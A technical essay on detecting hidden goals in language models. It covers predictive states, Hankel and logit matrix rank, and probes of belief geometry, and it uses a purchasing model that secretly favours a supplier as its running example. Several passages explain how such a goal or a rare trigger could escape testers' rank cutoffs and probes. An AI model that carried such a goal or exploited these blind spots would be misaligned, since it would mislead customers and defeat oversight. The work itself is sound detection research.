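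Predicting several later tokens separately can also miss a difference between states. In another example from Hu and colleagues, a source produces DAA, DBB, SAB or SBA with equal probability. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. Only a test of both letters together shows that they match after D and differ after S. Similarly, a purchasing model might recommend the favoured supplier for half of first orders and half of second orders whatever the opening, but always choose the same supplier for both orders when the opening includes a deadline. A test therefore has to cover the sequence of outcomes that the goal would produce.

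These sequences may have to be long. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a version of Connect 4 in which play continues until the board is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. For one pair of ordinary-sized boards, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them. A tester who picks long sequences at random could easily miss those that distinguish the boards.

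Perfect next-token predictions after every possible history would give the correct probability of every longer continuation, because the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The problem arises when a tester checks predictions at only one point in the text, or accepts predictions that are nearly right on average.

Studies of ordinary language models differ on how much a vector reveals about later text. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict features of a whole response, such as its length, from the model's activations on the prompt. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that activations before the first output token predict whether a model will decline to answer or make a formatting error. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict a model's later activations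 in an artificial language, but the results on long-range structure were inconsistent. A tester therefore can't assume that the latest vector contains a goal the model will pursue only later.

### Training models to form fuller states

Researchers have begun to train models whose vectors do summarize the whole future. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that uses the transformer's last-layer vector and the next token to predict the vector at the next position. In the ACA and BCB example, the vectors after AC and BC must differ because they lead to different last letters. If A and B shared a vector, the small network would receive the same input in both cases and could not predict both of the vectors that follow. Training therefore pushes the vectors for A and B apart.

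If the token and vector predictions are both perfect, each vector meets the two conditions in Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's theorem, so it is sufficient for predicting the whole future. Teoh and colleagues give their own proof and call such a vector a belief state, using the term more broadly than for a probability distribution over hidden states.

They tested the method on taxi routes in Manhattan, using data from Vafa and colleagues, who had found that transformers could predict legal turns almost perfectly while having an incoherent map of the streets. The new model and a standard transformer both chose legal turns 100% of the time. When two routes led to the same junction and had the same destination, the standard model continued them identically in 65% of cases and the new model in 71%. With random detours, 85% of the standard model's routes were valid, compared with 95% for the new model,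 though a model trained to predict several tokens at once also reached 95%. The next-token test did not detect these differences between the models, and even the best state was far from complete.

The gains on ordinary language were smaller. With 1.3 billion parameters, the best version averaged 59.2% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for standard training, but was slightly worse at predicting the next token. On short children's stories, its vectors were the most useful for predicting tokens up to 20 positions ahead. Teoh and colleagues did not study how the learned vectors are organised, so a tester would still have to find which part of a vector, if any, corresponds to a goal.

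A state can be poor even if it predicts the next vector with low error. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, points out that a vector that never changes is perfectly predictable but contains nothing about the text. Training on next tokens at the same time, as Teoh and colleagues do, penalises such a vector. Errors can also build up when a model predicts many vectors in a row from its own earlier predictions. In one of Hong's examples, the best possible predictor has an average squared error of 1 after one step and about 4.3 after eight. Forecasts of a late outcome may therefore be much less reliable than the one-step error suggests.

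Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi instead use random tests. Each test adds up a block of future observations with random weights and takes the cosine of the sum. They prove that, under certain conditions, if *p* numbers are enough to describe the state, the expected values of 2*p* + 1 such tests almost certainly identify it. For a state that is a single number, such as the belief in goal A, three tests are enough. They also tried different numbers of random tests on recordings of a worm's movements, with 41 measurements at each step, and three tests gave the best predictions.

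Random tests don't require the tester to guess the goal. But the theorem requires stationarity, exact expected values, and a block of future observations long enough for different states to produce different probabilities. The tests can miss a goal that acts only after the block ends. The theorem also covers only systems without inputs, and Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi leave language modelling to future work. The coordinates are also harder to interpret, since the expected cosine of a random sum has no obvious connection to suppliers. A tester could use random tests to look for differences she had not thought of, then write an ordinary test to find out what each difference does.

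## Testing with minimal realizations: how much memory the behaviour requires

A predictive state describes what a model will do after a given history. A tester can also ask how much information from that history the model must retain to behave as it does. If the purchasing model's replies depend on more retained information than the task explains, the extra information may include a goal. The tester can measure how much is retained by finding a minimal realization, the smallest system of a given kind that reproduces the observed input-output behaviour. The smallest finite machine, linear system and probabilistic model of the same behaviour can differ in size, so the result depends on the kind of system chosen.

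### Minimality in three settings

#### Finite automata

Suppose a machine counts ones from zero to three, starts again at zero, and reports only whether the count is even or odd. It has four states, but counts of 0 and 2 lead to the same reports whatever digits follow, and so do counts of 1 and 3. Merging each pair leaves two states. More generally, the Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that the smallest deterministic machine has one state for each class of histories that give the same results under every continuation. Causal states apply the same rule to probabilities, grouping histories that give the same probabilities for future outputs.

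*Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2012) uses the example of a machine that accepts a string only if it contains "ab". The machine needs three states: one for having already found "ab", one for having just read an "a" without having found "ab", and one for everything else. A fourth state that the machine could never enter would be redundant. A minimal machine can enter all its states, and for any two of them, some continuation of the string leads to different results.

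#### Linear systems

In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman found the corresponding conditions for systems of the form

next state = A × state + B × input

output = C × state

where A, B and C are matrices and the state is a list of *n* numbers that starts at zero. The system is reachable if some sequence of inputs can bring it to any state, which is true when the columns of B, AB, ..., A^(*n*−1)B together have rank *n*. It is observable if different states always lead to different outputs at some point under the same inputs, which is true when the rows of C, CA, ..., CA^(*n*−1) together have rank *n*. A linear system is minimal exactly when it is both.

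Suppose an accumulator keeps two copies of its running total and outputs the first. Every input changes both copies equally, so the system can never reach a state in which they differ. The second copy also never affects the output. Both ranks are 1, and a system that stores only one number can produce the same outputs.

We can also calculate the minimal size from behaviour alone. We give the system a single input of 1, followed by zeros, and record the outputs. We then write them in a square table, called a Hankel matrix, with each row starting one output later than the row above. If the table is large enough, its rank is the minimal size. The accumulator's outputs are all 1, so the rows are identical and the rank is 1. A system that repeats its input three steps later gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and its table has rank 3.

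#### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton is a similar model for strings of symbols. It has a starting vector, a matrix for each symbol and a final vector, and it assigns to a string the number

f(string) = starting vector × matrix of first symbol × ... × matrix of last symbol × final vector

*Singular value automata and approximate minimization* (2017) notes that a linear system's response to a single input can be written as a weighted automaton with only one symbol.

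The Hankel matrix of f has a row for every beginning of a string and a column for every ending, and each entry is the value of f on the two joined together. Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974 proved that the rank of this matrix is the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes f. If the rank is infinite, no finite weighted automaton computes f.

In the first version of the running example, where the goal G has to be inferred, the probability that the first *n* hints are all x is (0.7^*n* + 0.3^*n*) / 2. This gives the following block of the Hankel matrix.

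| Beginning | Then nothing | Then x | Then x, x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| x | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.185 |
| x, x | 0.29 | 0.185 | 0.1241 |

The third row equals the second minus 0.21 times the first, so the determinant of the block is 0. The top-left 2 × 2 submatrix has determinant 1 × 0.29 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, which is not zero, so the block has rank 2.

Dividing each row of this matrix by the probability of its history gives a matrix of predictions with the same rank. Even-Dar and colleagues use this connection to show that the size of the smallest automaton equals the linear dimension introduced with predictive states.

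The rank of a finite block is only a lower bound on the rank of the whole matrix, as Balle, Quattoni and Carreras (2012) point out in *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models*. Here the formula with two powers shows that larger blocks of x's would also have rank 2, but a tester rarely has such a formula. A block estimated from samples, by contrast, almost always has the highest rank its size allows, because random errors break exact relationships such as the one between the three rows. The tester then has to choose how small a contribution to ignore.

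### What Kalman's conditions imply for goals

Kalman also showed how to divide any linear system into four parts, according to whether inputs can change them and whether they can affect the output. The table shows a hypothetical, simplified purchasing model with one variable of each kind.

| Variable | Can a customer's messages change it? | Can it affect an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how urgent the order is | Yes | Yes |
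| Count of commas that no later step uses | Yes | No |
| Switch that makes the model favour the supplier, but that no message turns on | No | Yes |
| Leftover number that no step changes or uses | No | No |

Only the first variable is part of the minimal realization. The comma count is unobservable, meaning that it cannot affect the output, so it cannot be a hidden goal even if a probe can decode it perfectly.

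The switch is unreachable, so only an intervention can turn it on. If a tester patches the model's activations and the model starts favouring the supplier, she has shown that the switch works, but not that any conversation would turn it on. An attacker who can edit activations or retrain the model could still use the switch.

Both verdicts depend on the tester's choices. A variable is unobservable only relative to the follow-up inputs she allows and the outputs she records. If she records the model's messages but not its tool calls, she misses a variable that affects only which order form the model submits. Likewise, a switch that no customer message can turn on may respond to the developer's instructions, or to an optimised vector that corresponds to no token.

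The state's starting value also matters, because Kalman's test of reachability assumes that it is zero. If the switch starts "on", it affects every conversation without any message having to turn it on. This is how a built-in goal would appear in such a model. It would add little to the required memory, because a linear system can represent all its fixed tendencies with one extra number that always equals 1.

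Kalman's rank tests do not apply directly to a transformer, because it isn't a linear system. We can still ask whether any admitted text can produce a given value, and whether changing that value would alter any later output. These questions are harder to answer for a transformer than for a linear system, because a variable may affect the output only when another variable has a particular value, as with a rare trigger.

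### Why a goal direction depends on the coordinates

Behaviour determines a minimal model only up to a change of coordinates. Balle and colleagues show that if two minimal weighted automata compute the same function, an invertible matrix converts one into the other. So although a minimal model has no spare dimensions, behaviour alone does not single out one dimension as representing the goal.

The running example has two simple forms. The first stores, for each value of the goal, the probability that the goal has that value and the source produces the hints seen so far. After a single x, these probabilities are 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B. The second form stores the probability *p* of the hints so far and the probability *q* of the same hints followed by another x. After a single x, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.29. When another x arrives, *p* becomes *q*, and *q* becomes *q* − 0.21*p*. When a y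 arrives, *p* becomes *p* − *q*, and *q* becomes 0.21*p*. The two forms give identical predictions, but in the second, neither number corresponds to a particular goal.

Angles change as well. In the first form, the directions for "certainly A" and "certainly B" are at right angles. In the second, they are (1, 0.7) and (1, 0.3), which are 18 degrees apart. A researcher who used the angle between two goals to measure their similarity could get either angle for the same behaviour.

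The coordinates get their meaning from the predictions computed from them. In the first form, the chance that the next reply is "a" is (0.9*A* + 0.1*B*) / (*A* + *B*), where *A* and *B* are the numbers for A and B. In the second form, it is (2*q* − 0.5*p*) / *p*. Both give 0.66 after a single x. A claim such as "this combination of coordinates determines the chance of recommending the supplier" therefore holds in any coordinates, provided the tester converts the formula along with the state.

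Researchers can also fix the coordinates by convention. *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015) does this with the singular value decomposition of the Hankel matrix, which splits the matrix into independent components and orders them by size. This makes two minimal models easier to compare, but the tester still has to find out which predictions a large first component changes before connecting it to a goal.

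Hong proves a similar result for the vector from which a language model computes its next-token scores. Multiplying the vector by any invertible matrix, and the output matrix by that matrix's inverse, leaves every token probability unchanged. A trained network has particular weights, so a tester can locate a direction in it and intervene there, but she cannot recover that direction from the network's behaviour alone.

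Another of Hong's theorems concerns a vector with two parts. The first contains everything needed for the best possible next-token prediction. The second drifts at random, and the output matrix does not use it. If the model predicts its own vector several steps ahead without producing any tokens, the average squared error in the second part grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the token predictions from the first part are unaffected. The second part is unobservable in Kalman's sense, so if a researcher labelled it "the goal", no output could confirm or refute the label.

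In Hong's example, the second part never affects the first. But in a model that feeds its vectors back into itself, a direction that the output matrix maps to zero might still affect a later step, so the tester has to check later outputs before dismissing that direction.

### The smallest generator and the smallest predictor

The source in the running example flips a coin and remembers the result, so it needs only two hidden states. Someone predicting its output without seeing the coin needs infinitely many states, one for each possible lead of x's over y's. So the smallest system that generates a behaviour can be much smaller than the smallest one that predicts it from the visible past.

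Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) examine this difference in *AI in a vat*. They ask how small a simulated environment for testing AI agents can be without any agent being able to tell it from the original. Their definitions apply to any system that turns inputs into outputs, so a tester can also apply them to the language model itself.

Merging states that behave identically can shrink a large model of the behaviour. Rosas and colleagues show that this does not always give the smallest generator, because one state's behaviour may be a weighted combination of several others' without matching any of them. They know of no general method for finding the smallest generator with ordinary probabilities. If the model can use negative "probabilities" internally, simple linear algebra removes every redundant dimension.

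| Type of model | Size for the running example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest generator with ordinary probabilities | 2 states | Can be simulated step by step, and here each state is a value of the goal | The visible past may not reveal which state it is in |
| Smallest predictor | Infinitely many states | Anyone can work out its state from the visible past | Can be much larger |
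| Smallest model that allows negative weights | 2 dimensions | Never needs more dimensions than the others need states | Its internal states can't be sampled and are hard to interpret |

Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. The smallest predictor is the ε-transducer, the model built from causal states.

A text-only transformer is a predictor in this sense, because it cannot make a hidden random choice and remember it, as the source does. If it imitates the source perfectly, its internal state must reflect the lead of x's over y's, even though a two-state machine could generate the same text. A tester who bases her estimate on the smallest generator will therefore underestimate how much information the transformer must carry forward. The smallest generator is the right lower bound for a model whose memory updates are partly random.

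Neither size reveals whether the transformer stores the current lead or counts the hints again when a query arrives.

Rosas and colleagues also consider models that run backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes. If the purchasing model placed a suspicious order, a tester could use such a model to look for the earlier state that led to it. Some models can't run backwards and still reproduce the behaviour, because working out the state before a step may require knowing the inputs from earlier steps. Even then, a tester can calculate how likely each starting state was, given everything that followed. In the running example, if the source's first output is the reply "a", the probability that the coin chose A is 90%.

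### The rank of real language models

Nobody can write down the full Hankel matrix of a language model, but researchers have measured large samples of a related matrix. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, call it the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history. Each column combines a piece of text that might come next, called a future, with one token that could follow it. To fill in an entry, they

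1. join the history and the future and give the text to the model;
2. take the logarithm of the probability of the chosen token;
3. subtract the average logarithm over the whole vocabulary.

For the purchasing model, the history might be "We need forty chairs by Friday", the future might be "I suggest ordering from", and the token might be the first part of the supplier's name.

The researchers tested OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, a state-space model rather than a transformer. They took histories and futures from Wikipedia, and ran further tests on OLMo-1b with scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages. The largest matrices had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, such a matrix would have 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future, which reduced the number of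 entries to 5 billion.

A matrix's singular values measure the sizes of its independent components. In a matrix of rank 300, all the singular values after the 300th are zero. Golowich and colleagues found no such cut-off. The singular values roughly followed a power law, with the *i*th proportional to *i*^(−α), and α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b. Most of the other models and datasets also gave exponents slightly above 0.5. The singular values of smaller samples from the same matrix followed nearly the same curve.

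Above a threshold of 0.5, a fixed number of components can approximate the matrix to a given relative accuracy, however large the matrix becomes. Below it, high accuracy requires a number of components proportional to the size of the matrix. The researchers therefore describe the models as having approximately low rank. They also found that when low-rank versions of the matrix are used to reproduce the models' next-token probabilities, the error falls as a power law too.

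This structure comes from training. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, below the threshold. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in training, then rose slowly towards its final value.

#### A matching minimal model

Low logit rank also corresponds exactly to a simple kind of network, the input-switched affine network, which keeps a vector as its state. Each new token selects a matrix that updates the vector, and another matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token. Golowich and colleagues prove that such a network with *d* numbers in its state can reproduce a language model exactly if and only if the logit matrix has rank at most *d* wherever the text is divided into history and future. The network in their proof can use different matrices at each position. A network that uses the same matrices throughout may need up to *T* times as many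 numbers in its state for texts of *T* tokens.

The result resembles the theorem for weighted automata, but the two ranks count different things. The Hankel matrix contains probabilities and the logit matrix contains logarithms. In the running example, the Hankel matrix has rank 2. If the source produces only hints, the score for x when x's lead by *n* is

½ ln [(0.7*r*^*n* + 0.3) / (0.3*r*^*n* + 0.7)], where *r* = 7/3.

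No finite sum of powers gives this formula, so the exact logit rank is infinite. A tester who finds a logit rank of about 300 therefore can't conclude that the model has 300 hidden states, let alone 300 goals.

### What a power-law tail can hide

A power law has no natural cutoff, so these models have no sharp minimal dimension. The number of components needed depends on how much error the tester will accept.

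It is also very sensitive to that choice. With an exponent of 0.536, the relative error for an unlimited matrix shrinks in proportion to *r*^(−0.036), where *r* is the number of components, so halving the error would take more than 200 million times as many components. Golowich and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed number of components is enough for all possible text relies on the exponent staying above 0.5. The exponent is not much above that threshold, and they note that it tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures.

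The same researchers tried a different measure in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). They had OLMo2-1b generate 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, and measured the average absolute error of low-rank approximations. The error fell roughly as *r*^(−0.1), where *r* is the rank, so halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank.

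The scores for a single next token, by contrast, have a sharp dimension, but it reflects the size of the network's last layer and not how much the model remembers. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) used a model's rankings of possible next tokens to recover the matrix that produces its scores, and the singular values dropped abruptly at the width of the model's internal vector. As Golowich and colleagues explain, even if single-token scores had rank 1, the rank of the extended matrix could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

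A hidden goal could easily be among the components a tester discards. Suppose it is active after 1% of histories, affects 1% of columns, and changes the scores there by about as much as they typically vary. Its component would then be 1% of the matrix's total size. Under OLMo-7b's power law with 10,000 components, that is about the size of the 840th largest, and the researchers' approximations used at most 500. This calculation leaves out the largest singular value, as the researchers did when they fitted the curve. If the goal were active after 0.1% of histories and affected 0.1% of columns, its component would be smaller than any of the 10,000.

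The problem arises even in the running example, whose 3 × 3 block has singular values of about 1.35, 0.06 and 0. A tester who ignored singular values below 0.1 would discard the component that distinguishes a source with a hidden goal from one without. She would conclude that the rank is 1, meaning that the past makes no difference to the future.

In *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021) point out a further difficulty. Cutting off the small components of a Hankel matrix usually gives a matrix that is no longer Hankel, so the result may not correspond to any small automaton. They solve this for strings built from a single symbol, whereas language models use many thousands. In the single-symbol case, the best Hankel approximation is as accurate as the best approximation of any kind.

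A goal that adds very little to the rank can also be hard to find. According to the second paper by Golowich and colleagues, a model of logit rank 2 can implement a noisy parity rule, which depends on whether a secret selection of positions contains an even or odd number of ones, with occasional random errors. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can learn these rules from random samples. Such a trigger would need almost no memory, and a tester reading ordinary conversations would probably never work out the rule.

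The paper gives an efficient method for learning a model of approximately low logit rank by choosing texts and requesting the model's next-token scores after each one. The guarantee requires the error to fall much faster than the measured *r*^(−0.1) as the rank *r* grows, so it does not yet cover real models. However, a simplified version of the method learned a rank-4,000 imitation of a small story-writing model, and the imitation wrote readable but clumsy stories.

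### Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

Since the rank of a single model has no obvious normal value, a tester needs a reference, such as the same model before the suspect training. The measurements by Golowich and colleagues suggest this procedure:

1. Choose histories and futures that include situations in which the suspected goal would act.
2. Compute the logit matrix of each model for the same histories, futures and tokens.
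3. Compare how quickly the singular values fall, and whether the main components of both matrices relate the histories to one another in the same way.
4. Repeat the comparison with several versions of the reference model that have had harmless extra training.

The third step can use principal angles, which measure how far two sets of directions overlap. An angle of zero means both sets contain the same direction, and 90 degrees means a direction in one has no counterpart in the other. Golowich and colleagues calculated these angles for every pair of their models. All pairs of trained models overlapped substantially, including those from different developers. A tester should therefore expect substantial overlap with a reference model whether or not the suspect model has a hidden goal, and needs the harmless versions in the fourth step to show how much overlap is normal.

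The comparison can also miss a goal that adds no new component. For example, one model might reply "a" 90% of the time after every history, while another might do so 60% of the time. Each model's scores are the same for every history, so both logit matrices have rank 1 and their directions match exactly.

Subtracting the reference model's matrix from the suspect model's and analysing the difference would be more sensitive, because most of what the models share, including much of the long tail, would cancel. The model that replies "a" 90% of the time would differ from the other by about 0.9 in every score for "a". A goal that acts only after deadlines would appear as a block of changed scores, and the largest components of the difference would show which histories and futures to examine. The tester could then write ordinary tests for those situations. She would still need the harmless versions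 for comparison, because any extra training changes some scores.

No published study appears to have run either version of this test on a model suspected of having a hidden goal. Golowich and colleagues compared only ordinary models and one untrained model. The test takes a manageable amount of computation if the tester has a specific suspicion. Two hundred histories and 200 futures make 40,000 combinations to run through each model, compared with 100 million for the largest matrices in the Golowich study. The smaller matrix would also contain a much higher proportion of situations in which the goal could act, so the goal's component would be less likely to be lost in the tail.

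## Reading goals from the residual stream with probes

Causal states, predictive states and minimal realizations describe what a model has to keep track of to behave as it does, but not where in the network that information is or what form it takes. A tester who has the weights can look for it with a probe trained to predict, for example, the chance that the purchasing model will recommend the favoured supplier. Probing is only worthwhile if transformers hold these states in a form a probe can read.

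### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from artificial sources, for which they could calculate the correct belief state after any text. One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and writes the letters A, B and C. In one version, it stays in its current state 70% of the time at each step and moves to each of the other two 15% of the time. It then writes its new state's letter 60% of the time and each of the other two letters 20% of the time.

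An observer who knows these rules starts by giving each state a probability of one third. The table shows how the belief changes as letters arrive.

| Text so far | Chance of state A | Chance of state B | Chance of state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| B, A | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The order of the letters matters, unlike the order of the hints in the running example, because the hidden state can change between letters.

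Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new letter shrinks the set of possible points into a distorted copy of itself, closer to that letter's corner. Repeating this many times produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The training text is only a string of letters, so finding this fractal inside the model would be strong evidence that it tracks beliefs.

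At each position, the transformer's residual stream held 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that made

belief ≈ W × activations + c

as accurate as possible. The points it produced closely matched the predicted fractal.

Regression on many numbers can produce patterns that aren't really there, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each text with another text's belief, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

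A model that represented only the probabilities of the next letter would produce the same picture for Mess3, because Mess3's belief states can be calculated from those probabilities. The researchers therefore used a second source, which repeatedly writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the model's activations. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the next-bit predictions explained only 31%.

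Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all the layers to get this result, because no single layer contained the full set of beliefs. A tester who probes only one layer may therefore miss part of the state. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this source perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

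These experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. They showed that the beliefs are present in the activations but did not test whether the models use them.

### How attention builds the belief

The exact way to update a belief is one token at a time, combining the previous belief with each new token. Attention works differently, because it reads all the earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* examined how a one-layer transformer deals with this when trained on Mess3. Its attention step computes an approximation, which starts from the initial belief and adds a separate correction for each letter:

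estimate = initial belief + sum over letters of (belief given that letter alone − initial belief)

In the version of Mess3 described above, each letter's correction is multiplied by 0.55 at every later step. For the text "A, B", the formula gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13, close to the exact values of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. After a long run of A's, the formula gives state A a probability of 0.93, while the exact belief levels off at 0.82. The feedforward network then adjusts these estimates to approximately match the exact beliefs. A probe placed between attention and the feedforward network therefore finds a different pattern from one placed after both.

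The corrections can also be negative. If the source usually changes state at each step, a letter counts as evidence for a state at one step and against that state at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so a model with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs. A model with two heads learned the full version by using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

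This mechanism also shows why a probe can't distinguish a stored goal from a re-derived one. In a one-layer transformer, each cached value depends only on its own token and position. The model adds up the values again at every position, so a probe can read the complete belief there even though no position passes it to the next.

### Several hidden variables at once

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables, such as its topic, its language and what the writer wants. A model could track every combination of them or track each one separately. To test which it does, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small sources side by side and merged their outputs into a single token at each step. With three hidden dimensions per source, tracking every combination takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the sources separately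 takes 5 × 2 = 10.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, whereas tracking the combinations would have required 135. The directions used for different sources were also nearly at right angles to one another.

Separate tracking loses no information in this experiment because the sources are independent. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs about different sources depend on one another. The models still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made their predictions worse. They later used more dimensions when there was a lot of noise, but stayed at about ten throughout training when there was only a little.

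If large models behave the same way, a goal that doesn't depend on the topic might have its own small set of directions, and one probe could find it in many kinds of conversation. A goal that appears only with certain topics might not have its own directions, so a probe trained on other topics could miss it.

For some sources, such as the one Singh and colleagues cite, the state isn't a belief over any finite list of hidden states. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (ICML 2026) trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on an ordinary hidden Markov model and on two sources that no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. One of those two sources has a compact description in the mathematics of quantum states, and the other needs a still more general kind of state. In every case, a single linear map plus a constant recovered the compact state from the activations.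 *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reported similar findings. The networks run on ordinary computers, and "quantum" describes only the mathematics of the states.

These results are a reason to choose carefully what a probe predicts. Using a probe to estimate the probabilities of "goal A" and "goal B" means assuming that the model's state is a mixture of those two goals, which isn't necessary if the probe predicts the outcomes of chosen tests instead.

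### Evidence from large pretrained models

The strongest evidence for large models comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They tested six open language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out each source's rules from the sequence itself. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

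A linear probe could in general fit even random labels perfectly during training, because Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096 numbers at each position and each probe had only 1,000 training positions. The researchers therefore scored the probes on 4,000 other positions, where shuffled and random beliefs gave very low scores.

A more demanding control used activations from sequences in which each token depended on at most the previous one. The probe still scored surprisingly well for most types of source, so a high R² doesn't by itself show that a model tracks long-range structure. For most sources, though, the score was higher on the real sequences, and the size of this advantage correlated with what the theory predicted.

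Changing the activations to represent a different belief moved the models' next-token predictions in the expected direction. But Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next token influences later tokens. A goal that acts late in a conversation would depend on that part.

These sequences consisted only of the letters F, Q and V. *The Shape of Beliefs*, another 2026 study of pretrained models, used sequences of numbers and left natural language for future work. There is no practical way to calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, as *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) points out.

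Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden variable to readable text. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea amplified one of eight unrelated features in its activations. The active feature stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents and probed it for the correct belief about which feature was active.

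The probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active feature 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew all the rules. But another model, trained on text in which the feature jumped at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first model's score therefore came from recognising the current feature in the text, and only a small part from having learned how the features follow one another.

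Another approach is to train probes to predict the model's own answers. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had a language model read stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening each was after every sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations the model had computed while reading the story, before it saw the question. Changing the activations also changed the ratings.

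Large models represent beliefs about the hidden states of artificial sources, and probes can predict some of the models' judgements about ordinary text. There appears to be no comparable result for beliefs about goals in ordinary conversations.

### Believing that a source has a goal and having the goal

Even a probe that read such a belief perfectly would not show that the model has the goal. In the first version of the running example, a model that has seen one x has a belief of 0.7 in goal A. It samples its reply from a mixture of what the two possible sources would write, so it writes "a" with probability 0.66. A source that has goal A would write "a" with probability 0.9.

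A model reading a detective story may represent what the murderer wants, and a purchasing model has to represent what its customers want. If a probe detects a wish to favour one supplier, it may be picking up the model's belief about what a salesperson wants, because that salesperson's email appears in the transcript. The tester therefore needs to establish whose goal the probe is reading. This may be possible. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on exchanges between two agents hold separable beliefs about each agent.

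Some people go further and argue that a language model has no goals of its own. They think it has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and continues a transcript by working out which kind would have produced it. Simplex, a research organisation that works on belief states, similarly treats the different sources in a model's training data as different personas, and a prompt as evidence about which persona is writing. A hidden goal would then belong to the persona, and another prompt could bring out a persona without it.

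The main reply is that after training a model to imitate text, developers train it further to behave as an assistant, which can make one character appear in almost every conversation. If that character always favours the same supplier, the customer is harmed equally whether the goal belongs to the character or to the model. G. and Lindsey found that chat models predict their own replies with more certainty than other models' replies. This fits the idea of a stable character, but it doesn't show that the character has a hidden goal.

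A tester can check how stable the character is by adding more and more evidence for a different character and seeing whether the suspected goal persists. Suppose post-training raises the model's initial belief in goal A from 0.5 to 0.999. A single y would barely change this belief, but nine in a row would bring it below one half, and the replies would change with it. If post-training instead taught the model to write "a" 90% of the time regardless of the hints, no number of y's would change the replies.

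The model's own replies also count as evidence about the goal, so they can strengthen a character within a conversation. If the model sees one x and then happens to write "a" twice, the probability it assigns to goal A rises to 0.99. It then writes "a" almost as often as a source with goal A would, even though its initial estimate of the source was uncertain.

### Probing a model with a stated goal

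Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in a maze experiment. GPT-OSS-20B was given the complete maze as text, including its own position, the walls and the goal square, and chose one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to full of walls. The model's moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more complicated. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the maze's layout and not simply favouring certain directions.

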